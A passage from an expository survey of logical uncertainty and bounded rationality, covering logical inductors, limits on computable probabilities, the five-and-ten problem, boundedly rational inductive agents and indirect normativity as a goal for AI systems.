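By day 2 the process has published "φ if and only if ψ", and the prices have moved to 60 cents for φ and 50 cents for ψ. The trader sells one more share of φ and buys one more of ψ, which brings in another 10 cents. It now has $1 in cash, owns four shares of ψ and owes on four shares of φ.

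| World | Net worth after day 1 | Net worth after day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | $0.90 | $1.00 |
| φ and ψ both false | $0.90 | $1.00 |
| Only ψ true | $3.90 | No longer plausible |
| Only φ true | −$2.10 | No longer plausible |

The trader has made a dollar without knowing whether the door is locked. That alone does not exploit the market, but if the difference stayed at 10 cents forever, the trader would make another 10 cents every day at no risk. Its net worth would grow without limit and never fall below −$2.10, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

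When a proof of equivalence is very long, the trader has to be more careful. Until the process publishes the equivalence, a world where only φ is true remains plausible, and the trader's possible losses grow with every share. The trader would therefore take a small position, wait for the proof, collect the profit, and only then trade on another pair. Each wait might last centuries, but the market never closes, and infinitely many profits of a fixed size add up to an unlimited sum.

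### Finding prices that no trader can beat

The definition alone does not show that any prices satisfy it, and satisfying it seems circular, because the orders depend on the prices and the prices have to be set in anticipation of the orders. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy it at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, there would be no price at which the trader did nothing. Orders therefore have to vary continuously with price, so that a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones does neither at some price in between.

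Garrabrant and colleagues use this to find prices for a single trader. They define an adjustment that takes any list of prices for the sentences in the trader's order and raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, stopping at 0 and 1. The adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade in a sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. A computer can find a good approximation by trying lists of rational prices one after another. On day n it stops at the first list where the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world, so the gains over all days add up to less than $1.

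To deal with all traders at once, the construction merges them into one. It first replaces each trader with a series of copies that have budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, because otherwise a reckless trader's losses could hide a clever trader's profits. A copy's orders shrink whenever they might take it over budget in some plausible world. If a trader exploits the market, its losses have a limit, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does.

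The merged trader, or "trading firm", gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and on day n includes only the first n traders. The most that all the copies together can lose is

Σ b · 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ = $2,

where the sum runs over all k and b. If any trader exploited the market, a fixed fraction of its unlimited profit would therefore outweigh everyone else's losses, and the firm would exploit the market too. But each day's prices are those at which the firm gains almost nothing, so it makes less than $1 in total. It follows that no trader exploits the market.

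A simplified market with three traders shows how this brings the prices of equivalent sentences together. Let x be the price of φ and y the price of ψ, in dollars. One trader compares the prices as before. An optimist thinks φ is worth 80 cents and buys 2(0.8 − x) shares of it. A pessimist thinks ψ is worth 40 cents and buys 2(0.4 − y) shares of it, selling if the number is negative. The orders balance when

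10(y − x) + 2(0.8 − x) = 0 and 10(x − y) + 2(0.4 − y) = 0,

so φ costs about 62 cents and ψ about 58.

A gap of nearly 4 cents remains because the other two traders are paying for it. If the process has already published the equivalence, the trader that compares prices makes about 1.3 cents a day in every plausible world, and the optimist and the pessimist together lose the same amount. If this continued, at least one of those two would eventually use up its budget. Without the pessimist, the orders balance only when both sentences cost 80 cents, and without the optimist, only when both cost 40.

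### What holds for equivalent statements

Suppose a program can write down a sequence of pairs of sentences, (φ₁, ψ₁), (φ₂, ψ₂) and so on, taking a time polynomial in n for the nth pair. Suppose also that φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent for every n. Then in any logical inductor

Pₙ(φₙ) − Pₙ(ψₙ) → 0 as n → ∞,

where Pₙ is the price on day n. This follows from a more general theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues about linear constraints. If some weighted sum of sentences has the same value in every consistent world, its price tends to that value. Here the sum is φₙ − ψₙ, which is always 0.

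The length of the proofs makes no difference. Suppose two programs, A and B, decide whether door n is locked, and always agree. There may be no general proof that they do, but running both proves it for any particular door. Let φₙ be "A locks door n" and ψₙ be "B locks door n". These sentences are easy to write down even if the programs take 2ⁿ days to run. For large n, the prices of φₙ and ψₙ on day n are close together, although the process will not confirm that the programs agree about door n until long afterwards.

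The market can do this because confirmation of earlier pairs arrives, and traders that bet on the pattern grow rich. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to begin trusting the others. The theorem concerns the nth pair on day n, but this restriction matters little. Splitting a sequence into several shorter ones shows that the market also learns to handle two or three pairs a day. A related theorem shows that the gap stays small on all later days.

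Prices can be equal without being accurate. For example, the market may price both "A locks door n" and "B locks door n" at 50 cents for a long time. Similarly, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, and nobody can easily tell which, the seven prices in a group will add up to about $3 even while none is close to $1 or $0.

Other theorems concern the level of the prices, and they partly explain why an agent should choose 0.7 and not 0.2. For example, the market might price a sequence of statements that particular digits of π are 7s, where the digits are too far out for anyone to calculate in time. If no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence where 7s are unusually common or rare, the price tends to 10 cents. More generally, among sentences priced at around 80 cents, the proportion that are true tends to about 80%, provided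 it converges. So the probability of an unproved statement comes from how often similar statements have turned out to be true, and the traders' success determines what counts as similar.

### What the criterion leaves open

None of this constrains the prices on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, in any way, it is still a logical inductor. We could set every price on day 23 to zero, or price φ at $1 and ψ at nothing for the first million days. So nobody could ever show from an agent's finite record that it failed the criterion. The idle agent that never factors 8,633, and even the informed agent that has factored it, could be at the start of a sequence that meets the criterion.

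The prices of any fixed pair of equivalent sentences converge to the same limit, but no program can compute how long this takes. Suppose a program could compute, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Given an arbitrary sentence, we could then run two searches side by side, one for a proof of the sentence and one for a day on which its price violates the program's bound. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price tends to something below $1, and the second search succeeds. Together, the searches would decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which is impossible for Peano arithmetic. The same argument rules out a computable deadline for closing the gap between the prices of equivalent sentences, because every theorem is equivalent to "0 = 0".

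The construction is also too slow to be practical. It tries lists of prices one by one and checks each against every relevant assignment of truth values, for a growing number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but has influenced practical methods of combining forecasts. The construction also has no method for deciding which sentences are worth thinking about.

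"Logical Induction" defends its criterion mainly by showing how much follows from it. The paper lists 17 properties that philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty, including coherence in the limit, calibration and trust in one's own future beliefs. Its algorithm was designed to have only two of these, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, but the paper proves that it also has suitable versions of ten others. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning in the long run, but weaker evidence about an agent that must answer today, since most of the ten hold only in the limit.

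The difference matters for a use that Levine (2026) suggests in *Math for AI Safety*. Two programs that can read each other's source code play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. One known strategy is to cooperate only if there is a proof that the opponent will cooperate. But a program facing unfamiliar code may have to move before it finds a proof either way. Levine proposes that it could use a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" as its degree of confidence. The theorems would make such prices informative over a long series of opponents that an efficient program could generate, but they guarantee nothing about a single game on a given day.

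### Limits on any computable inductive logic

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show that no program can calculate fully coherent probabilities for arithmetic to arbitrary accuracy. They start from two requirements that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for an inductive logic. Its language should be rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be accessible to the people or machines that use them. Mercier and colleagues take the first to mean that the language includes arithmetic, and the second to mean, ideally, that the probabilities are computable.

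They begin with a 1982 system by Gaifman and Marc Snir. It gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and satisfies what is now called the Gaifman condition, which says that the probability that some number has property F is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. No formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities in this system, so they are also uncomputable. Such a formula would also define the set of arithmetical truths, as the sentences with probability 1, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that.

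If probabilities satisfy the Gaifman condition, requiring probability 1 only for the theorems of Peano arithmetic still forces every arithmetical truth to have probability 1. If a number with some checkable property exists, the axioms prove that it does, so the claim that it exists has probability 1. If every number has the property, each instance has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does the generalisation. Repeating this argument for more complicated sentences extends the result to all arithmetical truths.

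Mercier and colleagues therefore drop the condition. They require only that theorems have probability 1, and that the probability of "φ or ψ" be the sum of the two probabilities when the axioms prove that φ and ψ cannot both be true. Such probabilities can be *limit computable*, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, although nobody can tell when it has settled. One example is built by going through all sentences in order and accepting each one unless the axioms and the earlier choices refute it. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. A program can start by guessing that a sentence has no refutation and revise that guess if it finds one. Mixing several such assignments gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

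This is the best possible result. Suppose a program could compute probabilities of this kind to any accuracy. We could then go through the sentences in order, keeping either each sentence or its negation, so that all the sentences kept so far have a positive probability of being true together. At least one choice always works, and computing the probabilities accurately enough would identify one. This would produce a computable list that settles every question of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

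Mercier and colleagues do not discuss logical induction, but it fits their results exactly. A logical inductor's prices on each day are computable but not fully coherent. They converge to coherent prices that are only limit computable. These limiting prices must also violate the Gaifman condition. For each particular computation, the inductor becomes confident that it will not produce a contradiction from the Peano axioms, but the price for "the Peano axioms are consistent" converges to less than $1 because the axioms do not prove that statement.

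Mercier and colleagues conclude that limit-computable probabilities are useless to finite beings, who cannot tell from any finite amount of computation how close a guess is to the limit. This objection applies to a logical inductor's price for a single sentence. It is less damaging to the results about sequences, which concern the market's actual prices on day n rather than those it would eventually reach. Mercier and colleagues call for a middle ground between full coherence and no logic at all, and suggest either using impossible worlds or requiring only that an agent that has learned both A and that A implies B be certain of B. The second suggestion closely resembles Garber's 1983 condition.

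### Estimators for random questions

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a rival approach in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016). They ask how well an efficient program can do on average over a family of questions with a given probability distribution, rather than trying to assign a probability to every sentence.

For example, a program called an estimator might take the product of two large random primes and return a number between 0 and 1 as the probability that the smaller prime ends in 7. Its error is the average of (estimate − answer)², where the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The estimator is optimal if no polynomial-time program has an error smaller by more than a margin that shrinks towards zero as the primes get longer. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so if no efficient program can extract anything useful from the product, an optimal estimator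 will nearly always return about 0.25.

Equivalent questions then receive similar estimates, for a simple reason. Let P and Q be optimal estimators for two wordings that have the same answer for every product. A program that returns the average of P and Q is also efficient, and its error is

½(error of P + error of Q) − ¼ · (average of (P − Q)²).

If P and Q often differed by a lot, this program would have a clearly smaller error than at least one of them, so that one would not be optimal. The average of (P − Q)² is therefore at most 4ε.

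Unlike the theorem about logical inductors, this result does not require a market with a long history of earlier pairs. But it does require a distribution over questions, and it allows the two estimates to be far apart on rare questions. It is therefore of little use to an agent with one particular goal in two particular wordings, unless that goal can naturally be treated as a random draw.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, has taken a different approach. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu describe a *heuristic estimator*, a hypothetical program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of informal arguments about it, and returns a best guess. If the arguments show no connection between two quantities, the estimator treats them as independent. For example, a number near n is prime with probability about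 1/ln n. If we treat "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" as independent, we should expect infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. An argument that connects the two, such as that n and n + 2 are both odd or both even, would change the estimate.

Christiano and colleagues did not find an algorithm with all the properties they wanted, so heuristic estimation remains a research programme, whereas logical induction has an explicit construction. A heuristic estimator can also treat two sentences as unrelated until somebody supplies an argument that connects them, while a logical inductor has to discover the connection itself.

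## Learning to decide well without logical omniscience

A logical inductor, the market in mathematical statements, has sensible prices in the long run. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) reports that the obvious way to make decisions with these prices fails, a point it credits to Scott Garrabrant. That method is to choose the option with the highest expected reward, given that the agent takes it. It fails because of the options the agent does not take.

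Suppose that every day the agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. A rich trader bets heavily that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten, and all stakes are refunded if it takes the five. The market's estimates are now $5 for the five, which is right, and about $0 for the ten. So the agent takes the five, and the trader gets its stake back and makes the same bet the next day. Every bet about the ten is refunded, so no other trader can profit by correcting the estimate. The market can still satisfy the definition of a logical inductor while the agent takes the five forever.

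### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities can make the same mistake. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that knows its own program and the program that pays it. The payment program is simple: it pays $5 if the agent takes the five and $10 if it takes the ten. The agent's program has three steps:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the five, it gets $x, and if it takes the ten, it gets $y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
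2. If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though the five is never worth more than the ten.

To see why, let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0". Suppose S has a proof.

- The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
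- The payment program pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
- The agent does not take the ten. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the second half of S is true as well.

So if S is provable, S is true. This reasoning only involves reading two short programs, so the agent's proof system can reproduce it and prove "if S is provable, then S". Löb's theorem (1955) states that a system of this kind that can prove that sentence can also prove S. So S has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

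Löb's theorem has a short proof. We assume the system can prove that if S is provable, then S is true. Using Gödel's methods, we can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it can prove S. By our assumption, S is therefore true. This argument establishes "if L is provable, then S", which is equivalent to L. The system can carry out the argument itself, so it can prove L. It can then prove that L is provable, and so it can prove S.

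S is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, so the agent can't use it to work out what it would get if it did. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of S a spurious proof. An agent too weak to find that proof would take the ten. Since the agent's program determines what it takes, a world where that program takes the ten is an impossible world. Impossible worlds first came into this subject to represent what an agent has failed to work out, but here even an agent that has worked out everything needs them to compare its options.

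Löb's theorem also causes trouble for the standard logics of knowledge, as *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains. Its proof needs self-referring sentences and three assumptions. Two are the closure conditions for logical truths and for known implications, which Hintikka's account also has. The third is that whenever the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. Logics of knowledge usually also include "if the agent knows φ, then φ" for every φ, and by Löb's theorem every φ would then follow, including contradictions. The paper proposes two replacement logics in which the theorem can't be derived.

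### Attempts to repair the agent

Spurious proofs can mislead an agent even if its rule treats both bills alike. The rule in the example may seem unfair, since the agent takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default. Suppose instead that it looks for any proof about what both bills would pay, tries short proofs first, and acts on the first one it finds. With the simple payment program it takes the ten, because the correct proof is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a post about updateless decision theory (in which an agent considers what follows from its program choosing one way or another), shows that the agent can take the five if the payment program does a long calculation before paying the $10. The spurious proof can then be shorter than the correct one, which has to follow the calculation, because it only needs the fact that the agent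 does not take the ten.

So two payment programs that always pay the same amounts can lead the agent to take different bills. The agent is sensitive to the wording of the situation, not of the goal.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly when this kind of agent goes wrong. His agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given statement is provable. For each option, the agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that provably follows from taking that option. It then takes the option with the highest recorded payoff. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it checks first for each option. For example, it takes the five if it checks $5 first for the five and $0 first for the ten, but it takes the ten if it checks $10 first for both.

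Checking the highest possible payoff first is the only order that guarantees the best choice whatever the true payoffs are. If the agent could prove that it would not take the ten, it could also prove that taking the ten would pay the maximum, and so it would take the ten. A reliable proof system therefore contains no proof that the agent will not take the ten, so no spurious proof arises. Vladimir Nesov had earlier achieved the same effect with an explicit rule. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some option, and if it finds one, it takes that option.

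This rule is called "playing chicken with the universe." Benson-Tilsen is dissatisfied with it because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and might delete the rule if it could edit its program. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to probabilities.

For agents that use probabilities, the usual fix is exploration, which means taking every option now and then, at moments the agent cannot predict, so that bets about the ten sometimes pay out. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an option may have different consequences when the agent takes it unpredictably. Suppose an interviewer can read the source code of an applicant for a security guard job. Stealing as a rare experiment might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may excuse it as a one-off. An applicant that concluded from the experiment that stealing is worthwhile, and made a habit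 of it, would not get the job.

### Judging advice by its promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question of what reward an unchosen option would have given. In their theory, an agent faces one decision problem a day, each a finite list of options described in some language. On day t the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward as eₜ, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The options it did not choose have no defined reward. The agent aims only at the current day's reward, even if its choice affects later days.

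A *hypothesis* is a method that each day recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory judges an agent against a chosen class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** For every margin ε > 0, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T days is at most ε once T is large enough.
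- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It must follow the hypothesis on a set of test days, and on those days the hypothesis's record, which is the sum of reward minus promise, must fall without limit.

Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, whatever it chooses, and it can avoid having to test any hypothesis by always estimating 1, because no hypothesis can promise more. Together, the conditions require the agent to raise its estimate to match any promise that tests do not discredit, and then to obtain the reward it estimates.

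This solves the five-and-ten problem. If we count $10 as a reward of 1, an agent that always takes the five can estimate at most 0.5 in the long run. It therefore has to test the hypothesis that recommends the ten and promises 1, and in each test it gets exactly the promised reward. The hypothesis's record stays at 0, so the agent can reject it on only finitely many days. After the last of those days, the agent must estimate 1, and to earn that on average it must take the ten on all but a vanishing share of days.

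The theory also works for problems where assuming logical omniscience leads to contradiction. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option and 0 otherwise. An agent that always knew what it would choose, and always chose the best option, would have to choose the option it knew it would not choose. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the certain 0.5, because the other option pays 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

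The more common standard for learning agents is regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what the best adviser would have earned on the same days. Calculating regret requires a value for the options the agent did not take. Oesterheld explained on the podcast AXRP (2023) why he finds this unsatisfactory. Suppose that for every percentage point of probability that an agent gives to taking the left box, someone puts a million dollars in each of two boxes, and then adds one dollar to the right box. An agent that always takes the left box earns $100 million a day, but its regret is $1 a day. To minimise regret, it would have to learn to take the right box, which would earn it only $1 a day.

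An even simpler rule is to follow whichever method has earned the most per test. Oesterheld and colleagues show how biased testing can make this rule fail. Suppose each option is a number that pays its own value. One method takes the highest number, and another takes the lowest number above 0.5, if there is one. If the agent tests the first method only on days when every number is small, the second method will look better even though it is worse. Promises prevent this because the agent compares each reward with what the method promised on that day.

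### An auction among hypotheses

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one using an auction. Each hypothesis has an account of virtual money. Every day it bids the reward it promises, or everything in its account if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money until it can no longer outbid the others.

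A good hypothesis may be unlucky at first, so every hypothesis also receives an allowance. Each hypothesis's allowance must add up to infinity over time, but the average amount given out per day across all hypotheses must tend to zero. For example, hypothesis i could receive 1/(n·i²) on day n. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance, which on this schedule is about 12 after 1,000 days, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.012 a day on average.

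The auction adds very little to the time needed to run the hypotheses, because the agent only has to consider finitely many of them each day and find the highest bid. If each hypothesis takes time at most proportional to g(t) on day t, the agent takes time proportional to g(t)·q(t), where q can grow as slowly as we like. Computing a logical inductor's prices takes far longer. But the agent cannot be quite as fast as its hypotheses. If it were, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

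Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the theory with bets on π. On day t the agent can take either a known payment or a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. By day 100 that digit is more than 10³⁰ places out. Suppose that nobody can predict these digits in the time available, that half of them are 1s, and that the known payment alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. Here are three possible hypotheses:

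| Hypothesis | Recommendation | Promise | Average change in record per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Take the known payment | Exactly that payment | 0 |
| Digit | Take the bet on π | 0.49 | +0.01 |
| Jackpot | Take the bet on π | 0.90 | −0.40 |

Jackpot wins the auction whenever it can afford to, but it loses an average of 0.4 each time it pays its full bid, so it soon runs low on money. After that, if the other two have enough money to back their promises, Digit wins when the known payment is 0.4 and Sure wins when it is 0.6. The agent earns about 0.5 on half the days and 0.6 on the other half, for an average of 0.55. It would average 0.5 if it always followed Sure or always followed Digit.

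Jackpot keeps receiving its allowance, so it will win again from time to time, but ever more rarely. The agent therefore never settles permanently on the right choices. Oesterheld told AXRP that an agent asked to price a coin toss would converge to one half on nearly all days, but would still give every other available answer infinitely often.

### Lotteries and games

Three theorems generalise the example. According to the first, if an efficient program can pick out an option each day that is certain to give a reward of at least Lₜ, the agent's average reward will in the long run be at least the average of Lₜ. So nobody can run a Dutch book against the agent forever if it can always decline to bet.

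Likewise, if one option each day is an independent random lottery whose expected reward an efficient program can compute, the agent will almost certainly come to earn at least that expected reward on average. The important case for bounded agents is a sequence that logic already settles but that looks random, like the distant digits of π. Here Oesterheld and colleagues require that no program with as much time as the agent can select days on which the average payoff differs from the stated one. The agent then learns, without being told, to value a mathematical statement like a coin toss, and it earns at least the stated average.

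For games the results are much less definite. Suppose two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma every day. Each gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player can guarantee 0.25 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem that for any pattern of play in which both players average more than they could guarantee, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, each agent always ends up with at least what it could guarantee, provided it considers enough simple hypotheses.

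So these agents can learn to cooperate, although each cares only about the current day. In the proof, both agents cooperate and test nothing on most days. On a few days, which the hypotheses cannot predict, one agent tests every hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate of, say, 0.6, while the other agent defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 then gets only 0.25, so it seems to overpromise, although it would have gotten 1 on an ordinary day. The definition allows this because it doesn't specify on which days the agent must test hypotheses.

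That freedom makes the theorem weak as a prediction and permits agents that average barely more than 0.25. Oesterheld told AXRP that two exact copies would learn to cooperate, because whenever one defects, so does the other. But in his experiments with simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect, and he was unsure whether cooperation would arise without careful tuning.

### Two wordings of one ticket

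In this theory options are descriptions, so two wordings of the same option count as two options. Suppose every day a seller picks a new door whose number is prime, and offers the agent a choice between 60 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if the door is unlocked. On odd days the seller writes the door's number on the ticket. On even days the seller writes "the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of N", where N is a product too large for the agent to factor. On both kinds of day the door is unlocked 70% of the time, in a pattern the agent cannot predict.

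An agent might start by taking the ticket on odd days and the 60 cents on even days, which earns it 65 cents a day on average. Suppose a hypothesis recommends the ticket on even days and promises 69 cents. In tests it earns an average of 70 cents, so its record keeps rising and the agent cannot go on rejecting it. The agent must end up averaging 70 cents a day, which it can do only by taking the ticket on nearly all days. It therefore learns to take the ticket whatever its wording, without factoring any numbers.

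The agent learns the value of each kind of ticket without learning that the two wordings are equivalent. If the seller offered both wordings of the same ticket on one day, the agent could always choose the one that names the door and never form an estimate of the other. Extensionality is not part of the theory, so the agent comes to treat the wordings alike only because they pay the same and it sees both often.

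A wording that becomes rare enough has no such protection, even if it never stops appearing. Suppose the ticket that mentions N is offered only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the agent always estimates 70 cents on those days but takes the 60 cents. By day one million it has made this mistake 20 times and overestimated by $2 in total, or 0.0002 cents a day. The average overestimate tends to zero, so the agent can meet both conditions and keep making the mistake forever.

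The two conditions don't constrain any single choice. Changing an agent's choices and estimates on finitely many days leaves its long-run averages the same, and every record that fell without limit still does. An agent can therefore accept one wording and refuse the other on its first day without violating either condition.

### Choices that come only once

An engineer who has to decide whether a dam will hold cannot learn from a million collapses. The goals people care most about also tend to allow few trials, so a natural objection is that a theory of long-run averages offers no guidance where it matters most.

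Oesterheld and colleagues accept the limitation. They introduce their theory with a choice between a certain 0.6 and a bet on the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π. Taking the 0.6 seems clearly rational, but their agent need not do so the first time it faces such a choice. They reply that nobody can do much better, because a theory that tells an agent how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture, "cannot exist". They do not prove this, and an objector could ask for a theory that gives some guidance without finding the best use of ten hours. Elga and Rayo's theory, for example, recommends a choice in a single case, but it starts from the agent's existing probabilities and doesn't say where they should come from.

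A better reply is that the problems in the sequence can differ from one another. A hypothesis can be a general method, such as a way of checking calculations, that works on small decisions before a large one arrives. Hypotheses can also specialise, bidding on one kind of problem in ten thousand and promising nothing otherwise. This makes the theory relevant to an engineer who has never built this particular dam. But its guarantee still covers only the average over all days, which one disastrous day hardly affects.

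Learning can also be extremely slow. Oesterheld told AXRP that the speed depends on how soon the right hypothesis gets money and how much money goes to bad ones. On the schedule above, the second hypothesis on the list takes 31 days to receive a total allowance of 1, which is enough to back any promise in full. The tenth takes about 10⁴³ days. If the allowance on day n were 1/(√n·i²) instead, the tenth would need only about 2,600 days, but the limit on average overestimation over the first 1,000 days would rise from 0.012 to about 0.10, and the agent would spend more of its time following bad advice.

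Bad advice is more dangerous when choices are irreversible. An agent can check someone's predictions without acting on them, and a logical inductor can give an untested trader a tiny budget that barely moves the prices. But, as Oesterheld pointed out, someone who ignores advice to exercise more will never find out whether it was right. To test a hypothesis about what to do, the agent has to follow its advice, so if one of its hypotheses recommends disastrous actions, the agent will occasionally take one. The theory assumes that there is always another day, and that each day's reward lies between 0 and 1.

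Oesterheld suggested that the auction could account for the future by paying winners a discounted sum of later rewards. He had not analysed this in detail, but he saw a complication. A hypothesis with a good plan for the next 100 steps might not win all 100 auctions, so it would have to bid less in case a bad hypothesis took over halfway through.

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues proposed a standard that does apply to a single task. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better at the task. This moves the decision from the agent to its designer, who is also a bounded agent and may have only one chance to choose a program. Oesterheld and colleagues object that finding a boundedly optimal program is generally hard, whereas they can construct their own agents for any sequence of problems.

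## Goals defined by a computation the agent cannot finish

Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns what a ticket is worth because it collects a reward every day. With some goals, an agent never gets that feedback. Suppose an agent is told to open the door whose number a certain program prints, but the program would take 10¹⁰⁰ years to run. Exactly one door is correct, but nobody will ever be able to tell the agent whether it opened that door.

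Christiano (2012) proposed a goal of this kind for AI systems in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Nobody can write down everything that people value, but a designer might be able to describe a process that would work it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this strategy indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano's formalization was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without restrictions and not obviously bring about something terrible, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

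*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarises the program's two parts, a mathematical model of one person's brain and a simulated environment in which that person can spend centuries thinking about what is good, with powerful computers to help. The person eventually settles on a utility function, U, and the AI's goal is to maximise U. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines a similar goal, in which a program would work out a utility function for every adult human brain and combine these functions.

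The AI could never run such a program. It would have to simulate centuries of thought, as well as any calculation, however long, that the imaginary person gave the imaginary computers. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but hopeless to compute exactly, since the bound has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits. The prime number theorem estimates this number to within roughly one part in 10³⁰, but it doesn't help determine whether the number is odd or even. So an agent could do very well at a goal that depended on the number's size, but no better than chance at one that depended on its being odd.

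Christiano's goal is workable only if most of the choices an AI faces are like the question about size. Some surely are. For example, an AI does not have to simulate centuries of reflection to guess that the person would not want everyone killed.

### Acting on an estimate

In the usual formula for expected utility, the agent knows how much it values each world and is unsure which world it is in. Here it is unsure of the values themselves. Let U(*a*) be the number that the program would output for action *a*. The agent's rule is:

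*Choose the action* a *with the highest E[U(*a*)],*

where

E[U(*a*)] = Σ *x* · P(the program's output for *a* is *x*),

and the sum runs over all possible outputs *x*. For a logically omniscient agent, one of these probabilities is 1 and the rest are 0, so the formula does no work. For a bounded agent they are probabilities of unproved statements, such as a logical inductor's prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues show how to get an expected value from those prices. They use the term *logically uncertain variable* for a quantity that a formula pins down but that the agent may not have calculated. Suppose U(*a*) lies between 0 and 1, and the market prices four statements about it:

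| Statement | Price |
|---|---|
| U(*a*) is greater than 0 | $0.95 |
| U(*a*) is greater than 0.25 | $0.80 |
| U(*a*) is greater than 0.5 | $0.60 |
| U(*a*) is greater than 0.75 | $0.25 |

The estimate of U(*a*) is the average price, 0.65. This works because a number between 0 and 1 exceeds about that fraction of evenly spaced thresholds. More thresholds give a finer estimate.

The agent can use observations as well as mathematical reasoning to learn about the computation's output. A person can learn the product of two long numbers by reading a calculator's display. Similarly, an AI can learn about the output of a program that models a human being by asking people questions or watching what they choose.

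If U were a single number for how well everything turns out, the agent would also have to work out what that number would be if it acted differently. Since its choice is the output of its own program, this would bring back the five-and-ten problem. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano avoids this by letting U(*a*) be how good he would judge action *a* to be after ideal reflection. Every action then has a definite value, whether or not the agent takes it. The person who reflects still has to decide what would have followed from an action the agent does not take, so the difficulty remains within the definition of U. Christiano grants that a successful AI must be able to reason about such questions anyway. With this definition, the designers don't have to commit to a decision theory beforehand.

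He also argues that the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI. If an action would have good consequences that the AI cannot foresee, the AI has no reason to expect the person to approve of it, so whether the person would foresee them does not affect the AI's choice.

### When more computing is worth the cost

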